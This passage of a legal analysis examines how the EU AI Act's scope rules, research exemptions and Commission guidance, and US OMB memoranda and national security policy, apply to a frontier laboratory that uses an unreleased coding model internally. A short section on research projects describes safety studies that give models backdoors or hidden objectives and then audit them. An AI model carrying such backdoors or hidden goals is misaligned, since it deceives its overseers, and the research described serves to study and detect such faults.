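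This dispute may not matter for the largest models, because Recital 97 also says that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute is above a threshold, which the example laboratory's model exceeds twentyfold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers written before the Code of Practice was final, treats the recital's sentence as a third condition, so that the exception for internal processes applies only if the model does not pose systemic risk. On that reading, the exception never covers frontier models.

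The reading is plausible because "always" comes directly after the exception and would be an odd word to choose if the exception still held. A laboratory could answer that "relevant obligations" means those that already apply, so the sentence cannot extend them to a model that nobody has placed on the market. But that laboratory would be ignoring an earlier part of the recital, under which an integrated model counts as placed on the market.

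The duties themselves provide better arguments against the broad reading. The Act requires a public summary of the training content for every general-purpose model placed on the market. If internal use counted as placing on the market, a laboratory would have to publish a summary for a model it has not announced. It would also have to prepare documents for outside companies that want to build on the model, though none could. These duties make sense only for released models. The Act reserves risk assessment, incident reporting and protection against theft for models with systemic risk, and these duties make just as much sense for an unreleased model. This division fits the Commission's three-condition reading fairly well, although the Act itself does not divide the duties by whether a model is released.

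Pistillo also argues from consequences. If internal general-purpose models fell outside the Act together with the systems containing them, the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the strongest. This argument is weakened by the fact that nothing in Article 2 suggests a system would fall outside the Act because its model did. The system would remain covered, and only the duties attached to the model would cease to apply. Those are the substantive duties, however, so the practical result would still be close to the one he fears.

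### What the Commission's guidelines support

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list nine examples of placing a model on the market. In eight of them, people outside the company get the model or a product containing it, for instance through an API, a download or a mobile app. The ninth is a model that a company uses only in internal processes, if those processes are essential to the products or services it provides to others or affect people's rights in the EU. The guidelines also repeat Recital 97's provision on integrating a model into an AI system.

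The Commission thus accepts that a company can place a model on the market without giving it to anyone, which rules out the simplest reading of Article 2(1)(a) for enforcement purposes. But it does not treat all internal use this way. Pistillo cites the ninth example in support of the wide reading of "placing on the market" and quotes only the words "used for internal processes". The full example is limited to processes that are essential or affect rights, which are the ones the recital's exception does not cover.

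Neither the example nor the Commission's later questions and answers on the guidelines repeat the third condition, that a model with systemic risk can never benefit from the exception. The Commission may have dropped its earlier view, or it may have been giving examples for all general-purpose models and seen no need to single out the largest. The second explanation seems likelier, because the guidelines present their lists as illustrations that need case-by-case assessment. Still, the Commission's clearest statement in favour of covering internal frontier models is in an older and less formal document.

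The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them and has promised to update them as technology and the market change. It is slightly unclear whether it did so in 2026, because Mayer Brown dates guidelines on general-purpose models to both 28 April and 18 July of that year. However, the contents it describes, including the indicative threshold of 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model, are those of the text dated 18 July 2025. In September 2026, Slaughter and May still cited the remark that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability by its paragraph number in that text. The 2026 dates are therefore probably errors, and the 2025 reading of internal use appears to stand.

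### Duties that reach back before release

Some duties begin long before a model is ready, but they seem to apply only if the company intends to put it on the European market. The clearest example is the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the compute threshold for systemic risk, or once the provider knows that it will. Because companies allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start the large pretraining run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then; if it is below, the company must keep tracking the computing power it actually uses throughout the model's life. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the company reached it.

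For the example laboratory, this could mean notifying the European Commission months before the model wrote any code. But the duty falls on a "provider", and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. The Commission's questions and answers say the duty covers models "to be placed on the EU market", and its older answers similarly refer to models intended for release. A laboratory that planned to keep a model in California permanently would have a reasonable case for not notifying the Commission. A laboratory that had not decided would have a weaker case, since the Commission does not explain how firm an intention to release must be.

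If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission may on its own initiative classify the model as having systemic risk and fine the provider. The duties that come with this classification apply from the moment the model met the condition for it, so the provider may already have been in breach for months.

The other duty that covers the period before release is risk management. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development, release or use. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pretraining run, which excludes the small experiments before it. The lifecycle includes everything the provider later does to the model, so it would include six months of internal use if the laboratory then released the model in Europe.

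The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document published in July 2025, turns this into specific commitments that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security commits signatories to assessing systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including the period before release. They may continue to develop, supply or use a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The chapter lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so a signatory with a model like the example laboratory's would have to look for the ability its engineers were using.

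Kwon and Casper warn against reading the Code as a rule on internal deployment, though this wording makes it look like one. The Code applies only to models that the Act already covers and cannot extend the Act's scope. Pistillo likewise separates what a company must do before it releases a covered model from whether a model that it never releases is covered at all. If the laboratory drops its plan to release the model, the duty to have assessed it from the start no longer has a basis, unless internal use in the Union has already brought the model into scope.

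Even for signatories, the Code requires the most informative document, the Model Report, only when a company places a model on the market. This report includes detailed evaluation results and a description of the model's capabilities. For a model used only inside the company, Kwon and Casper find that regulators mainly receive reports of serious incidents and the company's Safety and Security Framework, which is its own high-level description of how it manages risk. Regulators would therefore not know what the model can do.

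Kwon and Casper accept that most internal models would count as placed on the market through Recital 97, but they do not discuss what this would mean for the Model Report. If they are right, the condition for the report would also be met, and the laboratory would owe the report when its staff in the Union started using the model, perhaps half a year before any customer saw it. If "placing on the market" in the Code instead means an actual release, the phrase has one meaning in the Act and another in a document written to apply it. A company would prefer to submit the report at release.

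A report filed at release would still cover some of what happened earlier. Signatories must describe how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also outline how they intend to develop it further over the following six months, including with the help of other AI models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could therefore learn about six months of automated AI research afterwards.

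### The example laboratory in three variants

Whether the Act applies to the example laboratory depends more on where its people are than on what the model can do. The table assumes that the laboratory does not plan to release the model in Europe.

| Variant | Own use in the Union | Deployer in the Union | Output used in the Union | Model counts as placed on the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access in San Francisco only | No | Probably not | No | No |
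| Access in Paris | Probably | Yes | Yes, but adds little | Probably |
| Only output sent to Paris | No | Probably not | Probably | No |

If only staff in San Francisco can use the model, none of the routes to coverage works well. One could argue that the Paris office makes the whole company a deployer located in the Union, because Article 2(1)(b) does not expressly require the use to happen there. Pistillo more sensibly reads the provision as limited to use within the EU, and a deployer's duties would be negligible in any case. A model that the Act would presume to pose systemic risk can therefore spend six months building its successor without its maker having any obligations to the EU for that work. Legislators chose this territorial limit deliberately, even if they did not have automated AI research in mind.

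If engineers in Paris also have access, the laboratory has supplied a system for its own use in the Union. The model inside that system counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, and the exception for internal processes probably does not apply. The laboratory should then notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. This conclusion can be disputed because it depends on a recital, a non-binding guideline and an old set of answers, but a cautious lawyer would advise the laboratory to assume that these duties apply.

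The laboratory could easily move from the second situation to the first by blocking the Paris office's accounts. Nothing in the Act forbids this, and the Commission accepts something similar when one company supplies a model to another outside the EU. If the supplier has clearly and unequivocally excluded the Union market, but the customer still brings a system containing the model to Europe, the Commission treats the customer as the model's provider. Exclusion is simpler for a laboratory that keeps a model out of its own European offices, since it controls both the supply and the use of the model, but its European researchers then cannot use the company's best tool.

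In the last variant, the San Francisco team runs the model and sends the resulting code to Paris, where colleagues use it. This is deliberate use of output in the Union, so the system probably comes within Article 2(1)(c). The model does not, because under Recital 97 a model counts as placed on the market when the system around it is made available there or put into service, and sending output to Paris does neither. The Act would therefore apply to the coding system, for which it prescribes almost nothing, but its systemic-risk duties would not apply to the model. The output rule is the Act's broadest territorial rule, yet it adds very little for frontier models.

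The difference between the first and last variants is also small. If the model in San Francisco writes code for a chat service that the company runs on servers in Europe, its output is used there even though nobody in the Paris office has seen it. The connection to Europe is weaker if the code only trains the successor in California. Europeans may eventually use the successor, but the successor itself is hard to describe as the older model's output.

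### Official statements since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, but it does not appear to have explained publicly at that point how the Act applies to internal deployment. Slaughter and May's September 2026 briefing sets out five areas of uncertainty for providers, but does not include models used only inside a company.

The AI Office may first answer this question in private. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, expects these to intensify after August 2026, and intends to use its formal powers when they fall short. If the Office has told a laboratory that it regards an internal model as covered, other laboratories and the public might not know.

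The most relevant recent statement is in the Commission's final guidelines on transparency, adopted on 20 July 2026, shortly before enforcement began. The guidelines cover, among other things, the duty to mark AI-generated content. Mayer Brown notes that they may exempt strictly technical industrial applications if only a limited number of professionals will see the output and the company will not share it externally. Such an exemption would be unnecessary if the Act did not cover systems used only inside a company, so it supports the view that own use brings a system into scope. But it also removes one of the few duties that might have applied to an internal coding tool, and it does not affect the duties for models.

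## What do the EU AI Act's research exemptions cover?

The exemptions cover AI that a developer builds and uses only for science, and most of the work on a model before anyone uses or releases it. They probably do not cover a general model that a company uses to build its next product. Once the example laboratory's engineers in Paris have access to its coding system, their use probably brings both the system and its underlying model under the Act, unless an exemption applies.

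The relevant clauses of the EU AI Act, which are easy to confuse, are Article 2(6), Article 2(8) and part of the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63). *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls Article 2(6) the scientific-use exemption and Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption, though the Act does not use these names. The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of either exemption, according to the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke.

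| Clause | What it takes out of the Act | Required purpose | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific-use exemption, Article 2(6) | A system or model, and its output | Scientific research and development only | Any other use, and probably release |
| Development-phase exemption, Article 2(8) | Research, testing or development work on a system or model | None | Placing on the market, putting into service, or testing in real-world conditions |
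| Exclusion in the definition, Article 3(63) | A model, from the category of general-purpose models | Research, development or prototyping | Placing on the market |

The scientific-use exemption (Article 2(6)) is for research done with AI, such as a biologist using a finished model to predict protein shapes. The development-phase exemption (Article 2(8)) is for research on AI, such as an engineer working on an unfinished chatbot. Even specialists confuse the two. *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Bizzaro and Napolitano, 2025) describes Article 2(8) as limited to systems developed solely for research and development, but that restriction belongs to Article 2(6). The distinction is harder to apply at a frontier laboratory, which uses one model to do research on another.

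### A system built and used only for science

Article 2(6) exempts an AI system or model only if it was developed "specifically" for scientific research and development and put into service for that purpose alone. The University of Girona's *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation* concludes that both conditions must be met, so tools already on the market do not qualify.

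Pistillo takes "specifically developed" to mean that the developer made the system or model solely for scientific research. On this reading, a general model that a company later lets its scientists use does not qualify. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a company that develops a system for diagnosing lung cancer and sells it to a university, which uses it only for research. The exemption does not apply because the company developed the system for use on patients. They are less certain about a melanoma detector whose developers abandoned their plans for hospital use halfway through and then finished it purely for research. The Act does not specify whether the scientific purpose must hold throughout a project.

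Companies are more likely to change their plans in the opposite direction, when a research prototype turns out to be worth selling. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether such a prototype loses its exemption retroactively. Nothing in Article 2(6) suggests that it does, and most of a provider's duties start only with release or first use. Bizzaro and Napolitano consider it practically impossible to check a trained model's compliance back to its origin. A frontier laboratory with good records of its training runs would find this easier than a university group whose members have moved on.

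Recital 109 appears to exempt more research than Article 2(6) does. It exempts people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the duties for general-purpose models, so scientific use alone would be enough. In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper for machine-learning researchers, Wernick and Meding (2026) cite the recital as confirming that these duties do not extend to scientific work. Pistillo objects that Article 2(6) requires both development and use for science, and that under a long line of Court of Justice judgments a recital cannot depart from an article. His objection is sound, but slightly awkward for him because he relies on Recital 97 to bring internal models under the Act. He would presumably reply that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means and does not contradict any article.

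The words "sole purpose" in Article 2(6) exclude anything that also has a use outside research. Pistillo cites Hacker, Engel and Mauer, who argued in 2023 that the exemption ends on public release because hardly any release has research as its only purpose. Wernick and Meding argue that even a release intended only for researchers falls outside Article 2(6), because the clause mentions only putting into service. Meszaros and colleagues assume that such a release is covered, treating it the same as putting into service. The wording favours Wernick and Meding, since Article 2(8) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service, while Article 2(6) mentions only the latter.

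Article 2(6) also exempts a qualifying system's "output", which presumably keeps the Act's rule on output used in the Union from applying to the results of a research system abroad. Once a company sold a new model, it could not claim that the model was exempt as the output of the exempt research agent that designed it, because the model would then have a purpose other than science.

### The line between science and product research

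The Act does not define "scientific", and Meszaros and colleagues note that EU law has no harmonised definition of scientific research. The best clue is in Recital 25, reproduced in the online AI Act Explorer. In it, legislators distinguished scientific research from "product-oriented research, testing and development activity", which they exempted only until release or first use. They added that any other AI system that people may use for research should remain subject to the Act. Pistillo infers that the exemption in Article 2(6) does not cover systems built to do product-oriented research. He therefore defines "scientific" mostly by exclusion, as research that does not aim at a product.

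A researcher's employer does not determine whether the work counts as scientific research. Wernick and Meding observe that research units at Google and Meta do work much like that of universities, and cite a commentator who accepted that the work of a unit such as Google Health could sometimes count as scientific. Pistillo raises the possibility that "scientific research and development" means projects in the sciences generally, not research on AI. In that case, even the most academic work on neural networks would have to rely on the other clauses for an exemption.

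He makes the line between scientific and product-oriented research more concrete by borrowing from REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which also separates the two. REACH defines scientific research as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Conditions are controlled if the researchers take steps to limit exposure, for instance by admitting only qualified people and collecting the waste. Product and process orientated research is "any scientific development related to product development" or the further development of a substance. The European Chemicals Agency's examples include scaling up a production process in a pilot plant and investigating what a substance could be used for.

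Pistillo derives two tests from this, scale and purpose. Scientific AI research would be contained work at laboratory scale. Product-oriented research would be any work that improves or scales up a model's capabilities, a product or the training process. His two examples of product-oriented research are a reinforcement learning method that fixes weaknesses in current systems and a way to use graphics processors, the chips on which companies train models, more efficiently.

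He has doubts about both the scale test and the purpose test. Some pure science is done on a very large scale. The paper in which one team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors. Purpose is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance which general findings will end up in a product. For example, a model might devise a new learning method that its maker then uses for the next generation of models. REACH doesn't appear to say whether scale or purpose takes priority when they conflict.

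The analogy with REACH has other weaknesses. REACH treats product research as a kind of "scientific development", whereas Recital 25 contrasts the two. REACH's one-tonne limit is also easy to measure, and the AI Act has no comparable limit for research. The most useful idea in REACH seems to be containment. Pistillo suggests that the chemicals rules may be lighter for scientific work because an accident under controlled conditions does less harm. By that reasoning, a very large model in an isolated computing environment could qualify for a research exemption, while a small one with unrestricted internet access might not.

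The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, defines research much more broadly. Its Recital 159 includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research in scientific research, with no limit on scale. If the AI Act used that definition, much of a frontier laboratory's work on capabilities would count as scientific and very little would be left of the product-oriented category in Recital 25, which is a strong reason not to apply the GDPR's definition to the Act.

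Article 2(6) also exempts a system from the AI Act entirely, whereas the GDPR only relaxes certain rules on reusing personal data and still requires researchers to apply safeguards such as anonymisation. Legislators can define research broadly when most of their rules still apply to it, but a full exemption calls for a narrower definition. Bizzaro and Napolitano, who want more certainty for researchers, add that the GDPR's research provisions have rarely worked well because the safeguards became bureaucratic hurdles, especially for small institutions.

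### Work before release or first use

The development-phase exemption in Article 2(8) does not require a scientific purpose, so it applies even if a company intends from the start to sell the result. Pistillo divides a model's development into experiments and planning, pretraining, and post-training, and leaves open whether the exemption covers all three stages. The phrase "any research, testing or development activity" suggests that it does.

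Such a broad reading conflicts with duties that apply before release, such as the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission about a training run that will cross the systemic-risk threshold. If the Act does not apply to development before release, a laboratory could argue that no such deadline can run. It makes little sense to answer that a later release makes the duty binding retroactively, because the deadline would have expired months before. The Commission's better argument is that a specific rule usually prevails over a general one, and that the notification rule would lose most of its purpose if it applied only from release. Wernick and Meding note that providers have to start planning for compliance during development in any case.

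Pistillo emphasises that Article 2(8) exempts work on a model but not work done with it. If the example laboratory's staff in Paris use the finished model to write code, that use is not exempt, although developing the model's successor still is. The exemption is harder to apply when engineers are still testing a model but have already begun to rely on it.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Wernick and Meding explain that this means testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. To test a high-risk system this way, a provider can follow the Act's testing rules, which require a written plan stating the test's aims, methods, location, participants and duration. It can instead use a regulatory sandbox, a controlled programme that a public authority sets up for trying out new systems. Meszaros and colleagues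 compare a real-world test to putting a system into service in a controlled environment, for example in a hospital for six months, with the patients' consent and the authorities' approval.

The Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" but not "real-world conditions", so it is unclear where a closed test ends. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a system that listens in a hospital room and sends conversations and diagnoses back to its developers, without showing doctors anything. If the system's purpose is to support diagnosis, they think this may already be a real-world test, because the developers are trying it out for that purpose. If the developers are only checking the hardware, the data connection or the effect of background noise, the work may still count as development. Bizzaro and Napolitano think the exemption ends earlier, once anyone uses a system in a real environment with real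 data. Meszaros and colleagues' approach, which is based on purpose, is closer to the Act's definition.

Neither approach suits a coding agent very well. A diagnostic system leaves the laboratory when it enters a hospital, but the example laboratory's agent is meant for use in the company's own offices. A trial on copies of old programming tasks is clearly closed. If the agent can change software that a live service depends on, it is doing its intended job, and the company has probably already put it into service. An evaluation with open internet access is also hard to call closed, because the agent could affect other people's computers.

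Losing the exemption would have little effect on the laboratory in these situations, because the special rules on real-world testing are for high-risk systems and writing software is not a high-risk use. The Omnibus has been moving these rules towards allowing more testing. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending testing outside sandboxes to AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I. For Section B products, it proposed letting member states make voluntary agreements with the Commission to allow such tests, and it expected the car industry to benefit.

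### The exclusion for models in development

The exclusion at the end of the Act's definition of a general-purpose model may be the most valuable one for a frontier laboratory. Article 3(63) leaves out any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" that has not yet reached the market, so the Act's duties for general-purpose models do not apply to it. The exclusion applies even if the research is not scientific and the company did not build the model for research. Putting the model into service does not end the exclusion, at least on the face of the article.

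The example laboratory could therefore argue that it has no obligations for its model, because it has not released the model and its engineers use it for development. Pistillo mentions the clause as support for the view that the Act does not cover internal models, though he does not share that view. In response, he again relies mainly on Recital 97. If putting the coding tool into service in Paris also placed the model on the market, the exclusion stopped applying then.

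Recital 97 also narrows the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that writes code for its successor and also answers customers' emails would not qualify. The article can be read more narrowly too, as covering only the development of the model itself. The mention of prototyping supports this reading, because a prototype is an early version of what its maker is developing. The laboratory's model would be hard to call a prototype after six months of routine engineering work.

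These are good answers, but they rely mostly on Recital 97. If a court did not treat internal use as placing on the market, the duties for general-purpose models would not apply to the laboratory under Article 2, and it would hardly need the exclusion. The exclusion therefore gives the laboratory a second argument for the same result, and both arguments depend largely on whether the court follows the recital.

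Wernick and Meding give the exclusion a larger role. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) mention "AI models" without specifying general-purpose ones, and they think the Act has separate exemptions for those. But the ordinary meaning of "AI models" includes general-purpose models, and Pistillo applies both articles to them. Wernick and Meding also read Recital 97 as containing a separate research exemption for models with systemic risk. This is probably a misreading, since the sentence they rely on limits the definition of a general-purpose model, whatever its level of risk.

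### Four research projects

Safety researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can study the fault. They call such a model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists use. In one experiment that Pistillo cites, researchers gave models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, then tested whether it survived ordinary safety training. In another, a team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then audited it. Pistillo considers such work scientific by both of his tests, because the researchers keep the model contained and do not aim to improve a product.

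Article 2(6) very probably exempts a model organism that a laboratory trains and uses only for study. This should hold even if the team started from a copy of a commercial model, since it developed the altered copy specifically for research. The exemption is less certain if the team then uses the faulty model to work out a repair for the company's product, which would be closer to Pistillo's examples of product-oriented research. The Act doesn't make containment a condition of the exemption. Under Recital 25, researchers are only expected to follow recognised ethical and professional standards, which is a light requirement for a model deliberately made dangerous.

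A small model built for interpretability research, which tries to work out how a network arrives at its answers, is the easiest case. Pistillo describes models that OpenAI built with an architecture similar to that of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. OpenAI forced most of their weights to zero to make the remaining computations easier to follow. Nobody would want to buy such a model, and it doesn't directly improve the company's products. It would probably also be too small to count as a general-purpose model, so its maker would have few duties even without an exemption.

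The example laboratory's coding agent is at the other extreme. The company did not develop its general model specifically for science, so the model would fail the first of these conditions even under the GDPR's broad notion of research. Building a successor for sale is also plainly product-oriented research.

The company could improve its position by training a separate model only for AI research and never selling it. That model would be "specifically developed", and the dispute would then be over whether the research was "scientific". The company would have a respectable case for the exemption if it used the model to study general principles of learning and published the results, but not if it used the model to tune its next commercial one. In practice an automated researcher would probably do both kinds of work, and then "sole purpose" would count against the company. But the same experiments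 can serve either aim, and an official would have trouble telling which one they served without access to the laboratory's internal plans.

A large physics project that uses a general commercial model raises the opposite problem, because the project's purpose is purely scientific but the provider developed the model for general use. The project's size should not matter if the work at CERN counts as science. Pistillo points to the word "or" in "AI systems or AI models", which might allow a system to be exempt when the model inside it is not. The physicists could then claim the exemption for software they built around the model, while the model's provider kept its duties. He treats this as an open question. The outcome would be reasonable, because the provider sells the same model to many other customers and the physicists would have few duties as deployers even without the exemption.

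The answer changes if a laboratory keeps an unreleased frontier model exclusively for physics. If it trained the model solely for that project, Article 2(6) should apply, however much computing power the training took. If it trained a general model and then reserved it for physics, the words "specifically developed" exclude the model from the exemption, although Recital 109 suggests the opposite. Whether the exemption applies would therefore depend on what the laboratory intended before training began, which outsiders would find hard to verify.

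### Too easy to exploit or too narrow to use

Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, said in 2023 that the research exemption in the draft Act could become "a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage", meaning that companies would present their work as research to avoid the rules. According to *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Aalborg University's announcement of a seminar she gave, she was concerned that the draft ignored how research now combines many disciplines and both public and private organisations.

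Meszaros and colleagues share this concern about the final text. They observe that some public funders require universities to partner with a company, even on projects with no foreseeable application. Dishonesty is therefore only part of the problem, since researchers acting in good faith may be unable to tell whether their work is purely scientific.

In a position paper, Wernick and Meding cite the legal scholar Michèle Finck for the view that the scientific-use exemption is precarious, and they join her in asking the EU to revise the Act or interpret it authoritatively. Their own argument is that scientists may lose the exemption by publishing their models. Leading machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish code and models with their papers, usually on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face, but under the Act, supplying a model free of charge can count as placing it on the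 market. For a high-risk system or a general-purpose model, the scientist's institution could then have to produce the same documents as a commercial provider.

An open-source licence does not solve this. Wernick and Meding note that the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk systems, and that open general-purpose models are exempt from only some of the duties. They suggest that authors could publish a model's weights without the surrounding system, because the high-risk duties apply to systems. That would not help with general-purpose models, which have their own duties.

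Wernick and Meding's argument is weakest on the condition that supply must be "in the course of a commercial activity". Under the Commission's Blue Guide on product law, this depends on factors such as how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions. Non-profit bodies can act commercially, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count. Wernick and Meding want a broader meaning that includes professional activity in general, partly because the Act also protects fundamental rights and expressly allows public bodies to be providers. This seems too broad for a university group that posts one model alongside a paper. Wernick and Meding concede that enforcers are unlikely to prioritise research organisations, and they worry mainly that cautious legal departments will stop researchers from publishing.

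Their argument is stronger for a company, which can hardly deny that it operates in a business context. This creates an odd incentive, because a frontier laboratory probably loses the exemption if it publishes a research model for outsiders to examine, but retains it if it keeps the model to itself and uses it only for science.

Both complaints can be right, because uncertainty affects organisations differently. A university without specialist lawyers may give up a harmless publication, while a large company can choose a favourable reading and defend it. For frontier laboratories, though, Colonna's fear applies less to the scientific-use exemption in Article 2(6) than to Articles 2(8) and 3(63). A commercial general model is unlikely to meet the conditions of Article 2(6). A laboratory can much more easily call its internal work "development", a word that the other two clauses use without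 requiring the work to be scientific.

### Guidance from the Commission

In its Omnibus proposal, the European Commission acknowledged that companies and researchers needed guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), and promised to work on it "with priority". It gave pre-clinical research and product development for medicines and medical devices as examples. The Commission repeated the promise in a separate statement, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which listed eleven sets of guidelines to develop during 2026 but mentioned guidance on the research exemptions in a separate paragraph, without a date of its own. Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026), a January notice on a Commission website, again reported the demand for clarification.

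The Commission has since issued draft guidelines on high-risk classification, after several delays (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), and guidelines on transparency (SCL, *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*, 2026). By early December 2026, it did not appear to have published any guidelines on the research exemptions.

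If the guidance follows the Commission's examples, it will mostly concern medicine. It could still help frontier laboratories indirectly, since drug companies also have to decide when scientific research becomes product development. But a drug company's research tool does not usually design its own next version, and the Commission has not indicated that it will discuss automated AI research.

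## Which US federal rules reach a private laboratory?

No federal rule now requires the example laboratory to report, test or restrict its model just because the company trained it or uses it internally. Federal rules can still affect the company if it sells to the government, if officials use a power such as export control against it, or if it breaks a law that applies to businesses generally. For about a year before January 2025, an executive order required companies to report very large training runs.

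| Subject | Under President Biden | Under President Trump | Who has duties now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' use of AI | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) | Agencies |
| Agencies' purchases of AI | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (April 2025); M-26-04 for language models (2025) | Agencies, and suppliers through contracts |
| National security uses | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Agencies, and suppliers through contracts |
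| Training very large models | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026), which is voluntary | Nobody |

### The OMB memoranda and suppliers

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, began the series in March 2024. It required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, list its uses of AI and apply safeguards where they affected people's rights or safety. OMB's *M-24-18* (2024) added rules for buying AI. On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced both with M-25-21 and M-25-22, but the clauses on scope barely changed. The administration dropped a requirement that agencies publish aggregate figures on uses they did not have to list individually, such as those of the Defense Department.

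A private company cannot violate these memoranda. A footnote in M-25-21 limits the memorandum to agencies' own use of AI and adds that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

If a laboratory sells to an agency, the rules reach it through contract terms. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that an agency renews after that date. The term closest to regulating a laboratory's research concerns training data. Under M-25-22, contracts must permanently bar suppliers from training "publicly or commercially available" AI on an agency's non-public inputs, or on the resulting outputs, without the agency's explicit consent. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the 2024 memorandum had no such bar.

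The literal wording does not cover a model that the supplier never releases or sells. The example laboratory could train an internal coding model on questions that officials typed into its chat service, and that model would be neither publicly nor commercially available. The gap is probably harmless, because agencies must also give suppliers guidance allowing them to collect and keep government data only when the contract reasonably requires it.

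M-25-22 does not cover AI that a contractor uses "incidentally" while doing other work. If the laboratory's engineers used their unreleased model to write software for an agency that had not asked for AI, the memorandum would not apply to the model. Agencies must still consider whether to require bidders to disclose such use.

A laboratory that sells an agency a model for a high-impact use, such as deciding who receives a benefit, does not have to open the model to inspection either. The agency must test the AI before deploying it, but if it has no access to the code, model or data, it can query the service and observe the answers, or send the supplier test data and get the results back.

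### Research, pilots and product trials

Both memoranda give agencies an exemption for research. M-25-21 does not govern an agency's use of AI for basic research, done to gain knowledge without a specific application in mind, or for applied research, done to find ways to achieve a practical aim. M-25-22 exempts purchases for basic, applied, and experimental research. Neither exemption covers research meant to develop a particular AI application for the agency.

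The US exemption has a different boundary from the EU's. Federal scientists can use AI for openly practical research, such as finding a better battery material, and remain exempt as long as they are not building an AI tool for their own agency.

Pilot programs have a narrower exemption. An agency may test a high-impact use without the minimum safeguards if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, where possible, let the people affected opt in or out.

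M-24-10 also exempted AI that an agency tested solely to decide whether to buy it. M-25-21 has no equivalent exemption, but this probably matters little because most of its safeguards concern deployment. M-25-21 excludes the development of test methods for general use, and this exclusion would cover much of what federal testers do with a frontier model. It also excludes an agency's assessment of an AI product whose provider is the target of an enforcement action.

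The definition of "agency" also excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including laboratories that do national defence research, such as Los Alamos National Laboratory. A frontier company could therefore supply a model to such a facility for highly consequential work without either memorandum applying directly.

The public lists of agencies' AI uses have similar gaps. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI in national security systems and in the intelligence agencies. It also excludes AI used for basic or applied research, with a qualification. Agencies that are unsure whether to list any other use should err on the side of listing it.

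### National security exclusions in the US and the EU

Neither M-25-21 nor M-25-22 applies to AI in a "national security system". Federal law defines such a system mainly by function, as an information system that an agency or its contractor uses for purposes such as intelligence, military command or weapons. Systems subject to the rules for protecting classified information also qualify. Covington's *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) notes that the Biden memoranda had the same exclusion.

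Other federal policies govern these systems. The first policy dedicated to them was the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024. It applied mainly to government. A framework issued with it prohibited some uses, such as removing human control from decisions to use nuclear weapons, and required safeguards for others.

President Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave officials 90 days to issue a new policy for national security systems and ordered a classified annex. The policy should be as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate.

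NSPM-11 also affects suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains. These rules limit a laboratory's freedom to retrain or withdraw a system it supplies to the military, but not what it does with a separate internal model.

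Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that private companies or public bodies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under Recital 24, a system with both military and civilian purposes remains covered, and an excluded system becomes covered if someone later uses it for civilian purposes or law enforcement. The Act leaves the regulation of excluded systems to the member states and does not require them to adopt substitute rules.

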